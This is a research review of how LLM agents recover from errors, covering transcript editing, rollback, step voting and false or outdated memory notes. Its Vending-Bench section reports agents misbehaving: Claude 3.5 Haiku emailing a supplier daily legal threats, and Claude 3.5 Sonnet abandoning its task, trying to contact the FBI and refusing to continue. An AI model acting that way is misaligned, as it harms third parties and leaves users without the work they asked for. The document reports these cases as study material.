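The horizon formula assumes that every error is fatal. If the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do lasting harm, the chance that a step ruins the task falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the horizon becomes

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

With 99% step accuracy, repairing half of all errors extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Repairing nine out of ten extends it to 693, the same as making a tenth as many errors. Recovery also allows self-conditioning to affect the outcome, because a run that recovers from its first mistake continues with that mistake in its transcript.

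Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents recover from errors without help. They collected 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop applications, and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models helped identify the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. An error counted as recovered if the agent's later actions removed the problem, whether or not the agent completed the task.

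Recovery rates varied with the model and the type of task. In desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. In a separate set of web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 recovered from 33%. The records of the web tasks contained no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries harder to identify. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the longest took 78.

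Duan and colleagues then asked whether recovering from one error helps with the next. They paired each error an agent had recovered from with every error that began later in the same run, which produced 613 pairs.

| Later error | Pairs | Agent recovered from the later error |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as the earlier one | 200 | 76.0% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% |
| All | 613 | 56.8% |

When agents recovered from two errors of the same type, the second recovery took no longer than the first in 79% of cases. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery.

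The sample can't show that the earlier recovery caused the later one. Every pair begins with an error the agent recovered from, so there is no comparison with errors that followed an unrecovered one. Some types of error are easy to fix. For example, an agent that notices when it has typed into the wrong box will probably notice the next time too, whether or not it remembers the first. The overall figure of 56.8% is only slightly higher than the 52% for all errors. Because one late error can appear in several pairs, runs with many errors have a large influence on the results.

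The same 200 pairs also show agents repeating a type of mistake they had already corrected. If an agent clicks on the wrong field, corrects itself and then clicks on the wrong field again, the study counts a second error, and a second recovery if the agent fixes it. The record of a successful correction may help the agent fix the next mistake, but evidently doesn't always prevent that mistake.

Agents completed tasks about as often when they recovered from only some of their errors as when they recovered from none. Among runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those where they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some. A run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so these may have been harder tasks. Still, the figures fit the horizon formula's assumption that a single lasting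 error is often enough to make a task fail.

Models seem to recover less often in ordinary conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models seldom recovered after making a mistake. Feedback may explain the difference. An agent operating a computer can see the result of each action, and a misplaced click is often obvious on the screen. In a conversation, a model may get no sign that an assumption is false unless the user objects.

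But agents also fail when they have evidence of their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions. The fault that led to the failure appeared within the first 18% of the run in half of the runs for which they report its position. In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent explicitly acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway.

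The sample includes only failed runs, and agents that fully recovered would usually have succeeded, so these figures are not recovery rates. No human checked the language model's full set of labels. In the runs where a human had already labeled the first faulty step, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time.

In 34 failed runs, agents responded to signs of trouble, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but never completely removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent soon returned to the same problem in a different form.

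## Whether to delete, correct or keep a recorded mistake

After an agent makes a mistake, the harness can leave it in the transcript, delete it or rewrite it. The experiments on self-conditioning seem to support deletion, since models did worse as the number of wrong answers in their history grew. However, some people who build agents advise leaving mistakes in the transcript.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes lessons from building Manus, a general-purpose agent that typically makes about 50 tool calls per task. One lesson is to "Keep the Wrong Stuff In". Ji argues that keeping a failed action and its error message in context makes the model less likely to try similar actions, and that erasing the failure removes the evidence the model needs to adapt. Leaving old entries unedited also saves money, because edits defeat caching, and with Claude Sonnet at the time, cached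 input tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones.

Ji gives no measurements for this rule, and he presents his advice as what worked for his team, not as universal truth. The rule is hard to reconcile with his warning that models imitate the behaviour they see in their context. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, for example, it often starts repeating similar actions, so he varies the wording and format of the record to break the pattern. He doesn't explain why a model would imitate its routine actions but learn from its failed ones.

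*Failure makes the agent stronger* starts from the observation that a model tends to repeat a failed call instead of recovering. It trains the model, with the failure still visible to it, to diagnose the error from the previous step and then propose a corrected call.

### Deleting a failed call

Gumaan found that small models become more likely to repeat a failed tool call once it is in the transcript. He also tested what happens when the harness removes the failed call. He gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, 24 simulated office tasks, such as looking up a contact or setting a reminder. The model had up to six steps for each task, and the harness handled its failed calls in one of six ways.

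| What the harness did with a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deleted both | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
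| Kept both and blocked the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the recorded mistake made repetition far more common because the model always chose its most probable output. Once the harness restored the context from before the failure, the model wrote the same call again. Gumaan points out that a model choosing with some randomness could still try something else, so the result applies mainly to agents that run with little or no randomness.

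The description named the tool and the kind of error, such as a badly formatted argument, but left out the text of the call. In a separate test on two models, a bare statement that the attempt had failed reduced the probability of repetition at least as much as the description. The benefit therefore came from leaving out the call's text. An error message that quoted the failed call, as Python's often do, made repetition slightly more likely. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, but that the change should not consist of adding the failed call itself.

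The methods that reduced repetition did not increase the number of solved tasks. Blocking repeated calls left the success rate unchanged, and the lower rates for deletion and description reflect a difference of only two tasks out of 24. The model solved four more tasks when instructed not to repeat calls. Gumaan does not guess why, and the instruction's effect on repetition was too uncertain to count as a reduction. The model also often wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a call, which editing the transcript would not fix. Ji may well be right that an agent needs to know about its failures, but a very small model seems better off without their exact text. Ji's experience is with far more capable models. In SmolLM2, the only model family Gumaan tested at several sizes, the larger models copied less.

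### A truthful note or a falsified action

Pakhomov and colleagues studied larger models and mistakes that had already changed the agent's environment. They paused an agent partway through a task and saved its history and the exact state of its environment. They then edited either the history or the environment and let a model continue. Because they could restore the same moment repeatedly, they could compare the effects of different edits.

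Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent uses tools to work out which item belongs in each empty square of a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and then enters it. The researchers chose 319 moments, each two-thirds of the way through a task, when an agent had entered a wrong item and the environment had accepted it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each moment with four versions of the history, all of which left the wrong item in the grid.

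| Version of the history | What the researchers changed | Is the wrong entry visible? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing, apart from filler to equalize length | Yes | 50.1% |
| Falsified action | The agent's call and its receipt now show the correct item | No | 43.7% |
| Truthful note | A message at the end identifies the error and gives the correct item | Yes | 65.8% |
| Neutral note | A message of the same length at the end gives no information | Yes | 50.6% |

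Recovery is the share of target squares that held the right item when the run ended. The targets were the next three squares that still needed the right item, or two if only two remained. They usually included the square with the mistake.

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points compared with the neutral note, while the falsified action lowered it by 6.4 points compared with the original history. The gap between these effects was 21.6 points, and it was large for both models. The neutral note made no clear difference, so adding a message did not help in itself.

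Both edits showed the model the correct item, whereas the original history showed only the wrong one. Falsifying the action still lowered performance by 6.4 points, so the models weren't simply copying the values they saw. One possible explanation is that a model uses its history to judge what work remains and doesn't return to a square that seems finished. But 4.1 of the 6.4 points were lost on other target squares, and the researchers have no explanation for that. The truthful note raised performance by 15.2 points, of which 11.6 came from the square it named.

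In the invoice example, falsifying the action would mean changing "$1,840" to "$1,480" in the transcript while the database still showed $360 outstanding. The agent would then read that it had entered the right figure and would have little reason to check the row again.

Further runs tested which part of the truthful note mattered. A message that identified the wrong entry but gave no replacement had no clear effect. A message with only the correct item raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original history, compared with 16.5 points for the full note in the same set of runs. Pointing out a mistake was not enough to improve recovery, at least when the environment had accepted the wrong entry without reporting an error. Ji's advice concerns actions that visibly fail, where the error message may suggest what to change. The researchers took the correct items from the benchmark's answer key,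 which a harness in ordinary use rarely has an equivalent of.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of truthfulness, because the two edits differed in other ways. The note came as a message from the user, whereas the falsified entry appeared as the agent's own action. This may matter because earlier research found that some older models catch errors more readily when the errors appear to be the user's. The edits also differed in whether the wrong item stayed visible and whether there still seemed to be work to do. A false note and a truthful edit to the original entry would help separate these factors, but the experiment included neither. It also had no version that only deleted the wrong entry.

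Each run also had a limit of 24 steps, and 71% of runs used them all (60% with the truthful note and 80% with the falsified action), so some of the gap in results might reflect unfinished work. But the gap was already 26 points after six steps, when more than 92% of the runs in every version were still going. A more serious limitation for studying self-conditioning is that neither of the models that continued the runs was reading its own mistakes, because the histories came from Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

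### When the receipt and the database disagree

The second experiment changed the environment as well as the history. It used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent writes Python code to carry out a user's request. GPT-5.5 worked on each of 65 tasks until it first made a successful change to the apps' data that left the task unfinished, such as creating a draft email.

Pakhomov and colleagues then varied the receipt and the database independently. The receipt was either the app's original confirmation or an error message stating that "no application data was changed". The database was as it had been either before or after the change. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continued twice from each of the four combinations, giving 260 runs per combination. The table shows how many runs completed the whole task.

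| | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reports success | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 127 of 260 (48.8%) |
| Receipt reports failure | 118 of 260 (45.4%) | 100 of 260 (38.5%) |
| Effect of the success receipt | −16.9 points | +10.4 points |

The interaction measures how much the effect of a success receipt depends on the state of the database:

(127 − 100)/260 − (74 − 118)/260 = 71/260 ≈ 27.3 percentage points

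The interaction would be zero if the success receipt had the same effect whatever the database contained. The two combinations with an accurate receipt had similar success rates, 45.4% and 48.8%, so it mattered little in those cases whether the agent still had to make the change.

An agent can skip a step it still needs to take after reading a false report of success, or repeat one it has already taken after reading a false report of failure. In 40 of the tasks, where the change had added a new row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of runs when the receipt wrongly reported failure, compared with 4% when it correctly reported success.

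After a receipt reporting success, the models repeated the request in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was present, so they must often have discovered the true state themselves. But they did not check reliably enough to cancel the effect of a false receipt.

The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The interaction was positive at the 95% confidence level for seven of the eight models, reaching 62 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o mini showed no clear interaction. It resent the request in more than half of its runs under every combination, which suggests it made little use of the receipt.

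The wording of the receipts may explain part of the result. The failure message explicitly ruled out any change to the data, but the success message was only the app's usual brief confirmation. Every model except GPT-5.5 was again continuing another model's work. The 30-step limit stopped only 4 of the 1,040 main runs, so it can't explain the interaction here.

In a similar test on AgentCE-Bench, the interaction was much smaller, at about 4 points. Rewriting the history lowered recovery by 5.5 points when the grid still contained the error. When the researchers also corrected the grid, rewriting the history had no clear effect on average. Correcting the environment may therefore remove most of the harm of rewriting the history without making the rewriting useful.

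Pakhomov and colleagues chose when and how the history and the environment would disagree, so their success rates don't show how often this happens in practice. The agents' original runs give some idea. On AgentCE-Bench, agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 runs finished, and 393 of those ended with a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed. On AppWorld, all 72 changes reported as successful had taken effect. In these environments, the agents' own wrong entries caused trouble much more often than false receipts did.

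### What a diagnosis adds

A harness has to find a mistake before it can correct it. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for runs that end badly without any visible failure. The method picks a step that may have caused the bad outcome and replays the run with a correction at that step. If the outcome changes, the method uses this as evidence to refine its diagnosis.

Pakhomov and colleagues also tested how hints in an agent's history affect its ability to correct an error. Agents succeeded 78.7% of the time with a correct hint, 46.3% with a placebo and 35.6% with no hint. The placebo produced about a quarter of the correct hint's gain, perhaps because any hint prompts the agent to look again. The rest of the gain depends on the hint's content. On AgentCE-Bench, the neutral note had no clear effect, so the benefit of merely prompting the agent to look again may vary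 with the task.

Correct diagnoses are harder to obtain in practice, and retries guided by an automatic diagnosis show more modest gains. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers 1,068 failed attempts at reasoning problems, a retry with a diagnosis succeeded 18.5% of the time and a plain retry 15.1%. Only 32.9% of the failures contained a false equation that the researchers could locate. In 51.6% of those, it was the first step. The share of failures with a correct beginning worth keeping is therefore at most

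0.329 × (1 − 0.516) ≈ 16%

For the other 84%, fixing the solution meant solving the problem from scratch. The model averaged only 27.8% on these problems overall, and a stronger model might leave more usable work.

The most useful kind of hint also varies by task. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, agents scored 17.2 with hints about specific errors and 10.3 with a hint about the final failure alone. On 35 software problems from SWE-bench, agents given either kind of hint solved one more problem than agents simply told to try again. Agents given a hint about only the most important errors did worse than those told to try again, apparently because the hint left out context they needed to write a working fix.

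### Starting again

Restarting in a fresh context removes all the old mistakes from the transcript. Gumaan cites an analysis by Yang (2026), who fitted a statistical model to software-repair results and estimated that the error rate was about seven times as high when a failed attempt remained in the context. Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry. Gumaan's own results suggest that clearing the context helps only if something differs on the retry, such as randomness in the model's choices or a short description of what failed.

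A restart works best on a short task that has no lasting effects on the environment and a result the harness can check, such as a programming exercise with automatic tests. The harness can also run several attempts separately and pick the best one. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) notes that this kind of selection has produced reliable gains, and found much more room for improvement from choosing among finished runs than from intervening in a run in progress.

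Restarts are riskier once the agent has changed something outside its transcript. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's early decisions can alter external state, and that a blind retry does not diagnose what went wrong. An agent that starts over with no record of having created a draft email may create another, much as Claude Sonnet 5 added duplicate rows after a false report of failure. An agent that has to restart in a changed environment needs an accurate list of what it has already done, or an instruction to inspect the environment before acting.

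### Rolling back the transcript and the world together

A rollback returns the agent to a point before the mistake and undoes the mistake's effects. Pakhomov and colleagues mention two existing ways to do this, either replaying the agent's earlier actions up to the chosen point or restoring copies of the context and the environment saved at that same point. Both methods keep the transcript consistent with the environment.

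Rollback saves the most work on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and the harness notices every error immediately. If each error sends the agent back to the beginning, let *E*<sub>*t*</sub> be the expected number of steps it takes to get *t* in a row right. To get there, the agent first needs *t* − 1 correct steps and then takes one more, which sends it back to the start with probability 1 − *p*. So

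*E*<sub>*t*</sub> = *E*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*<sub>*t*</sub>

and solving this from the first step onward gives

*E*<sub>*t*</sub> = (*p*<sup>−*t*</sup> − 1) / (1 − *p*)

If the agent only has to redo the failed step, the expected number is *t*/*p*. At 99% accuracy per step, the difference soon becomes enormous:

| Length of task | Expected steps with restarts | Expected steps with rollback of one step |
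|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 173 | 101 |
| 500 | about 15,100 | 505 |
| 1,000 | about 2.3 million | 1,010 |

Real rollbacks will save less because harnesses seldom detect errors immediately. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the decisive error in a failed run often comes early, and going back that far discards most of the work. That work may include good decisions that the agent will have to make again.

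Rollback also restores the context in which the agent made the error, so it can lead to the same loop as deletion in Gumaan's test. The harness could add a short note about the abandoned attempt. In the invoice example, it would restore the database row and then note that an earlier attempt misread the total, that the invoice shows $1,480, and that the wrong entry is no longer in the database. The note would be accurate, but none of these experiments tested rollback with a note.

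The method suits work in which the harness can save and restore everything the agent touches, such as files in an isolated folder or a test database. It can't undo a payment to a supplier or an email that someone has already read. In those cases, the agent has to take a new action, such as requesting a refund, and its transcript should keep both the mistake and the correction because both happened.

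### Voting on one step at a time

If a task consists of very small steps, a harness can try to catch each error before it enters the history. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that did this to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

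MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which receives only the information it needs for that move. The system samples answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning move and the resulting position to the next agent. It also discards responses with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

Suppose each response is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong responses agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. The probability that the right answer wins a step is

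1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error:

| Required lead *k* | Responses right 90% of the time | Responses right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 0% | 34% |
| 4 | almost 0% | 99% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% |

At 99% accuracy, reaching a lead of four takes just over four responses per step on average. The system completed the 20-disk puzzle without error, and Meyerson and colleagues report that relatively small models without extended reasoning were enough.

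Majority voting helped only slightly in the running-sum experiment, where every answer started from the same long history of mistakes. MAKER's agents never read such a history, so their own past errors can't influence them. But each agent depends on the position it receives, and a wrong position would pass to every later agent, so the vote has to come before the handover.

The approach needs a task that someone has already divided into steps. Each step must be simple enough that the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one, and a compact description of the current state must contain everything the next agent needs. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions, though a short conventional program can also solve it. Meyerson and colleagues chose it as a test of reliability and left open how a system could find suitable steps for itself. Research or software design would be a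 poor fit because an agent often has to choose the next step based on everything it has learned so far.

Voting can still suit parts of a larger job. An accounting agent could have several separate readers extract the total from each invoice, and enter a figure only once it had a clear lead. That would probably have caught the misread $1,840, provided the readers made their errors independently. If a smudge on the scan made the same wrong figure look most likely to all of them, that figure would win the vote.

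## Wrong and outdated notes within one long task

When an agent writes a misread figure in its notes, the mistake becomes harder to catch than it was in the transcript. Other notes are correct when the agent writes them but become wrong because the world changes.

### How a note outlives its evidence

In the invoice example, the agent's note records that $360 is outstanding but leaves out the invoice text and the reasoning behind that conclusion. The model may have reasoned that the company "seems to have" underpaid, but a word like "seems" is easy to leave out of a short note.

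At the next compaction, the summary will probably repeat the note, because an unpaid balance looks important. The invoice text is then gone from the context, but the model rereads the summary at every later step. If the model mentions the balance in a new message, the next summary will draw on both that message and the old summary. One misreading can then appear in several places that seem to confirm one another.

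Now suppose the agent reads the invoice correctly and notes at 9 a.m. that the company has not paid it, and a colleague pays it at noon. The agent would have to check the account again to learn of the payment, because the invoice and the morning's bank statement would still support the outdated note. With the misread total, the agent could find its mistake by rereading the original invoice, but might not find it by checking the company's database, where it had entered the wrong figure itself. An agent therefore needs its original sources to catch notes that were always wrong, and current information to catch notes that have gone out of date.

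### Gemini's goals in Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how false notes affected a very long task. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the Game Boy game *Pokémon Blue* on a live stream. The model finished its first run in 813 hours, while Zhang was still changing the harness. The second run, with the finished harness and a newer version of the model, took 406.5 hours.

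Zhang's harness added each action to the context and replaced the actions with a summary every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns, it compressed the summaries again. A false belief from turn 50 could therefore be summarized twice by turn 1,000, with no record left of what had prompted it. The model also kept a list of three main goals, along with contingency plans and other aims.

One false goal involved a thirsty guard in *Pokémon Blue* who blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, an item that does not exist in the original. Gemini adopted the goal of getting the tea several times, and spent many hours searching for it or trying to give it to the guard. The mistake probably came from descriptions of the remakes in its training data. Failed searches did little to correct it, perhaps because a player who looked in the wrong places would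 also fail to find the item.

*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for when false statements about the game fill many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. These statements could take a very long time to undo, and the model kept repeating them and pursuing impossible goals. One of its plans was to walk in and out of a house to try to get a guard to move. Another was to let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would send it back to a healing centre, at the cost of half its money.

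A reviewer did not reliably prevent this. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and tried to spot hallucinations, but the report lists this reviewer as one of the causes of the fixations. A reviewer that reads the same false goals and summaries can easily accept them too. The map was safer because the harness filled it in from the game's memory as the player explored, so the model could not record a false location there.

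For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game's events and item locations. This seems to have prevented several hallucinations, though it may also have kept the model from using some useful knowledge. The shorter playing time does not measure the effect of the instruction, because the model and the harness had also changed.

The agent also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, though the report calls this observation anecdotal. Drew Breunig, who writes about building with language models, distinguishes this problem from context poisoning and calls it "context distraction". In context distraction, a model relies too heavily on a long context and neglects what it learned in training. The two problems are hard to tell apart in a game like this because a stuck agent's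 long history is also full of failed actions.

A long context alone did not stop Gemini from planning. Separate instances, prompted only to find a route, often worked with more than 100,000 tokens and still found paths of up to 50 actions. But their task was narrower, and they had no long list of goals to pursue.

Claude also relies on notes of this kind when it plays Pokémon, which Anthropic presents as a success for note-taking. A false entry could misdirect Claude just as a correct one helps it.

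### A business that had not failed

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine for months. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices, while a sub-agent does the physical work, such as restocking the machine. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for 10 days in a row. In most of the experiments, the model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save information in a scratchpad and two databases.

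Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, often after the same small misunderstanding.

When an agent orders goods, it receives an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes that the goods have arrived and tells the sub-agent to put them in the machine. The sub-agent reports an error because the delivery comes later in the day. The agent could check again that evening, but it often looks for another explanation and starts to act on it.

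This sequence can produce both kinds of false record. A morning note that "the goods have arrived" is wrong when written, while a note that "the goods are missing" is correct at first but outdated by the evening. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, although the goods had arrived long before.

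In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine for the same reason. It also misread the rules, believing the business would fail after 10 days without sales, and announced that it had closed it. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, which was evidence that the business was still open, but the model took the charges for theft and tried to report them to the FBI. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that there was no business left to run.

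The notes file probably contributed little to the false belief. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them back. The belief could persist because Sonnet kept restating it in new messages, which stayed in the 30,000-token history after older ones had dropped out.

The worst run by o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, also began with a misread delivery. The model later began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. Its history filled with examples of the wrong format, so self-conditioning is a plausible cause. Replacing those messages with correct calls would have tested that explanation, but Backlund and Petersson did not do this.

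Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and was still producing nothing useful at message 970. Around message 1,081, it noticed from the date of a delivery email that the goods had arrived after its last attempt to restock. It told the sub-agent to try restocking again, and sales resumed.

### Whether a full context is to blame

Sales usually stopped partway through a run. Backlund and Petersson tested whether growing context was responsible by comparing, for each of nine models, the average day its 30,000-token history filled up with the average day it stopped selling. The correlation across models was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its history did.

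The low correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its history did not fill up until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even that would not show that a full history causes failure. A model that sends many messages per simulated day both fills its history and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days, so the two dates would tend to be correlated anyway.

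The timing is more informative than the correlation. The history stops growing once it is full, so growing length cannot explain a collapse 51 days later. Backlund and Petersson conclude only that growing length is not the sole cause. Losing old messages could still contribute, because an agent may forget an order once the email about it leaves the history.

They also gave GPT-4o mini histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It performed worse with more history, as Gemma3 12B did in the running-sum experiment when it saw more of its past turns. But a longer history contains more text of every kind as well as more old mistakes, so the mistakes may not explain the decline. The result is also tentative because each setting had only five runs, and their results varied widely.

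### Later vending tests

The models tested in the first Vending-Bench are now old. Andon Labs, the company where Backlund and Petersson built it, has since released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the new version adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that the best models earn only a small fraction of that.

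Agents may have a low average balance even if they no longer derail. Five steady runs that each end with $4,000 have the same average as four that end with $5,000 and one that ends with nothing. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents running vending businesses, makes the general point that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. Andon Labs thinks models are getting better at staying coherent over long periods but still lack some of the analytical skill needed for a high score. If so, poor pricing or purchasing may explain much of the remaining gap.

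### False values planted in memory

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from false records by planting them. Their system answers questions about long conversations that include text and images and span several sessions. It writes a record of each turn, merges records that describe the same thing, and retrieves the few that seem most relevant to a question.

The researchers chose questions the system had answered correctly. They altered the records that held the necessary facts, let the conversation run to its end and asked the questions again. For comparison, they repeated each test with the original facts but reordered the sentences, because any edit can change a model's later output, even if the facts stay the same.

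| Change to the record | Cases | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after reordering only | Error still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False value added | 133 | 45% | 2% | 80% |
| Fact removed | 130 | 28% | 3% | 65% |

A false value raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points and a missing fact raised it by 25, possibly because a gap leads the system to use another record, while a false value looks like the answer. Of the wrong answers that followed a false value, 97% quoted the altered record as evidence. Requiring the system to cite its notes would therefore not have prevented these errors, because it was already quoting false notes accurately.

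False values in memory raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else there supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when other records or images did. Compaction may therefore make a wrong note more dangerous, since it removes the original text that could have contradicted the note.

The system was also poor at finding the false values. It found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases when the researchers did not tell it whether its answer was right. When they did tell it, the system usually attributed the error to its own reasoning, because the record it had cited seemed to support the answer.

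In these tests, the system answered questions about past conversations and took no actions that could have exposed an error. By contrast, an agent that restocks a vending machine gets an error message if the goods aren't there. Such messages didn't always help in the Vending-Bench runs, but the 43-point increase may still overstate the harm in tasks with frequent feedback. It may understate the harm in tasks where an agent copies one mistake into many records, because the researchers planted only one error at a time.

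### When the facts change

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested notes that start out correct but become outdated. Their main experiment has 160 tasks in four phases of 40. In each task, the agent chooses a tool and records what worked. A hidden rule determines the right tool, and in the third phase the rule reverses, which makes the earlier notes wrong. They ran this with 50 random sequences of tasks, then repeated it with real data files. A third test involved users whose preferences had changed.

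| Type of memory | Hidden rule | Real files | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every record in use | 21.0% | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| No memory | 30.9% | 29.8% | 83.7% |
| Retires contradicted records | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.2% |

The table shows success rates during the reversal. In all three tests, an agent that kept every record in use did worse than an agent with no memory. Replacing each old record with the latest one did not help with the hidden rule, where the success rate was also 21.0%. This memory stored only successful choices, so the old record stayed in use until the agent happened to succeed with a different tool.

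Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for memory to do more harm than good. Suppose an agent retrieves an outdated record with probability *x* and then follows it with probability *y*. The agent fails a share *xy* of its tasks because of outdated records. If its other records raise its success rate by *b*, memory makes it worse off whenever

*xy* > *b*

In these three tests, a fixed program chose the actions so that random variation in a model's output would not affect the comparison. The 21.0% therefore does not measure how language models behave. A language model might doubt an old record, which would make *y* smaller. With user preferences, the best version of the new memory did no better over the whole test than having no memory, so it mainly avoided harm.

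Another test did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 58.3% when the memory kept every version of a fact and 89.0% when the memory retired the old ones. The model also scored 89.0% when the latest value simply overwrote the previous one. Overwriting works well when a new value is stated plainly, but less well when the agent has to infer from its failures that something has changed.

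### Retiring a record

TEPA gives each record a key for its subject, such as "delivery status of order 17", and a value for the current claim. New evidence with the same key but a different value counts against the old record. If *s* observations support a record and *f* contradict it, TEPA estimates the probability that it is still valid as

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA retires a record if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow to remove a record with a long history of success. After 40 supporting observations, it would take 95 contradictions to bring *q* below 0.3. TEPA therefore also retires a record if its recent success rate falls below 0.34. If that rate covers the last three results, two contradictions are enough.

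Retired records move to an archive that the agent doesn't normally see but a person can still examine. They can return to use if the facts change back. Most of the remaining failures in the hidden-rule test happen because of the delay before records are retired. A 95% success rate over 40 tasks means two failures on average, mostly just after the reversal.

The method depends on correct keys. When the researchers gave the memory a wrong key 20% of the time, success in the hidden-rule test fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. The right key is obvious for a delivery status but not for a note that "the business has failed", so an email about one delivery might not count as evidence against that note.

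Retiring records also failed on harder memory tests. Zhou and colleagues report that it scored 4% on questions that required several linked facts, compared with 8% for keeping everything. In a test with a very long history, retiring records scored 0% and keeping everything scored 35%. They attribute these failures to difficulties in selecting and combining records, which retirement doesn't address.

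### Recording sources and dates

A note that links to its source lets the agent go back to the original evidence. Jiang and colleagues use such links in their repair method, which starts from an answer and looks for each fact the answer depends on. The system first searches the records it retrieved, then the rest of its memory, then earlier versions of those records. If the fact is missing or wrong in all of them, the system rewrites the record from the original conversation.

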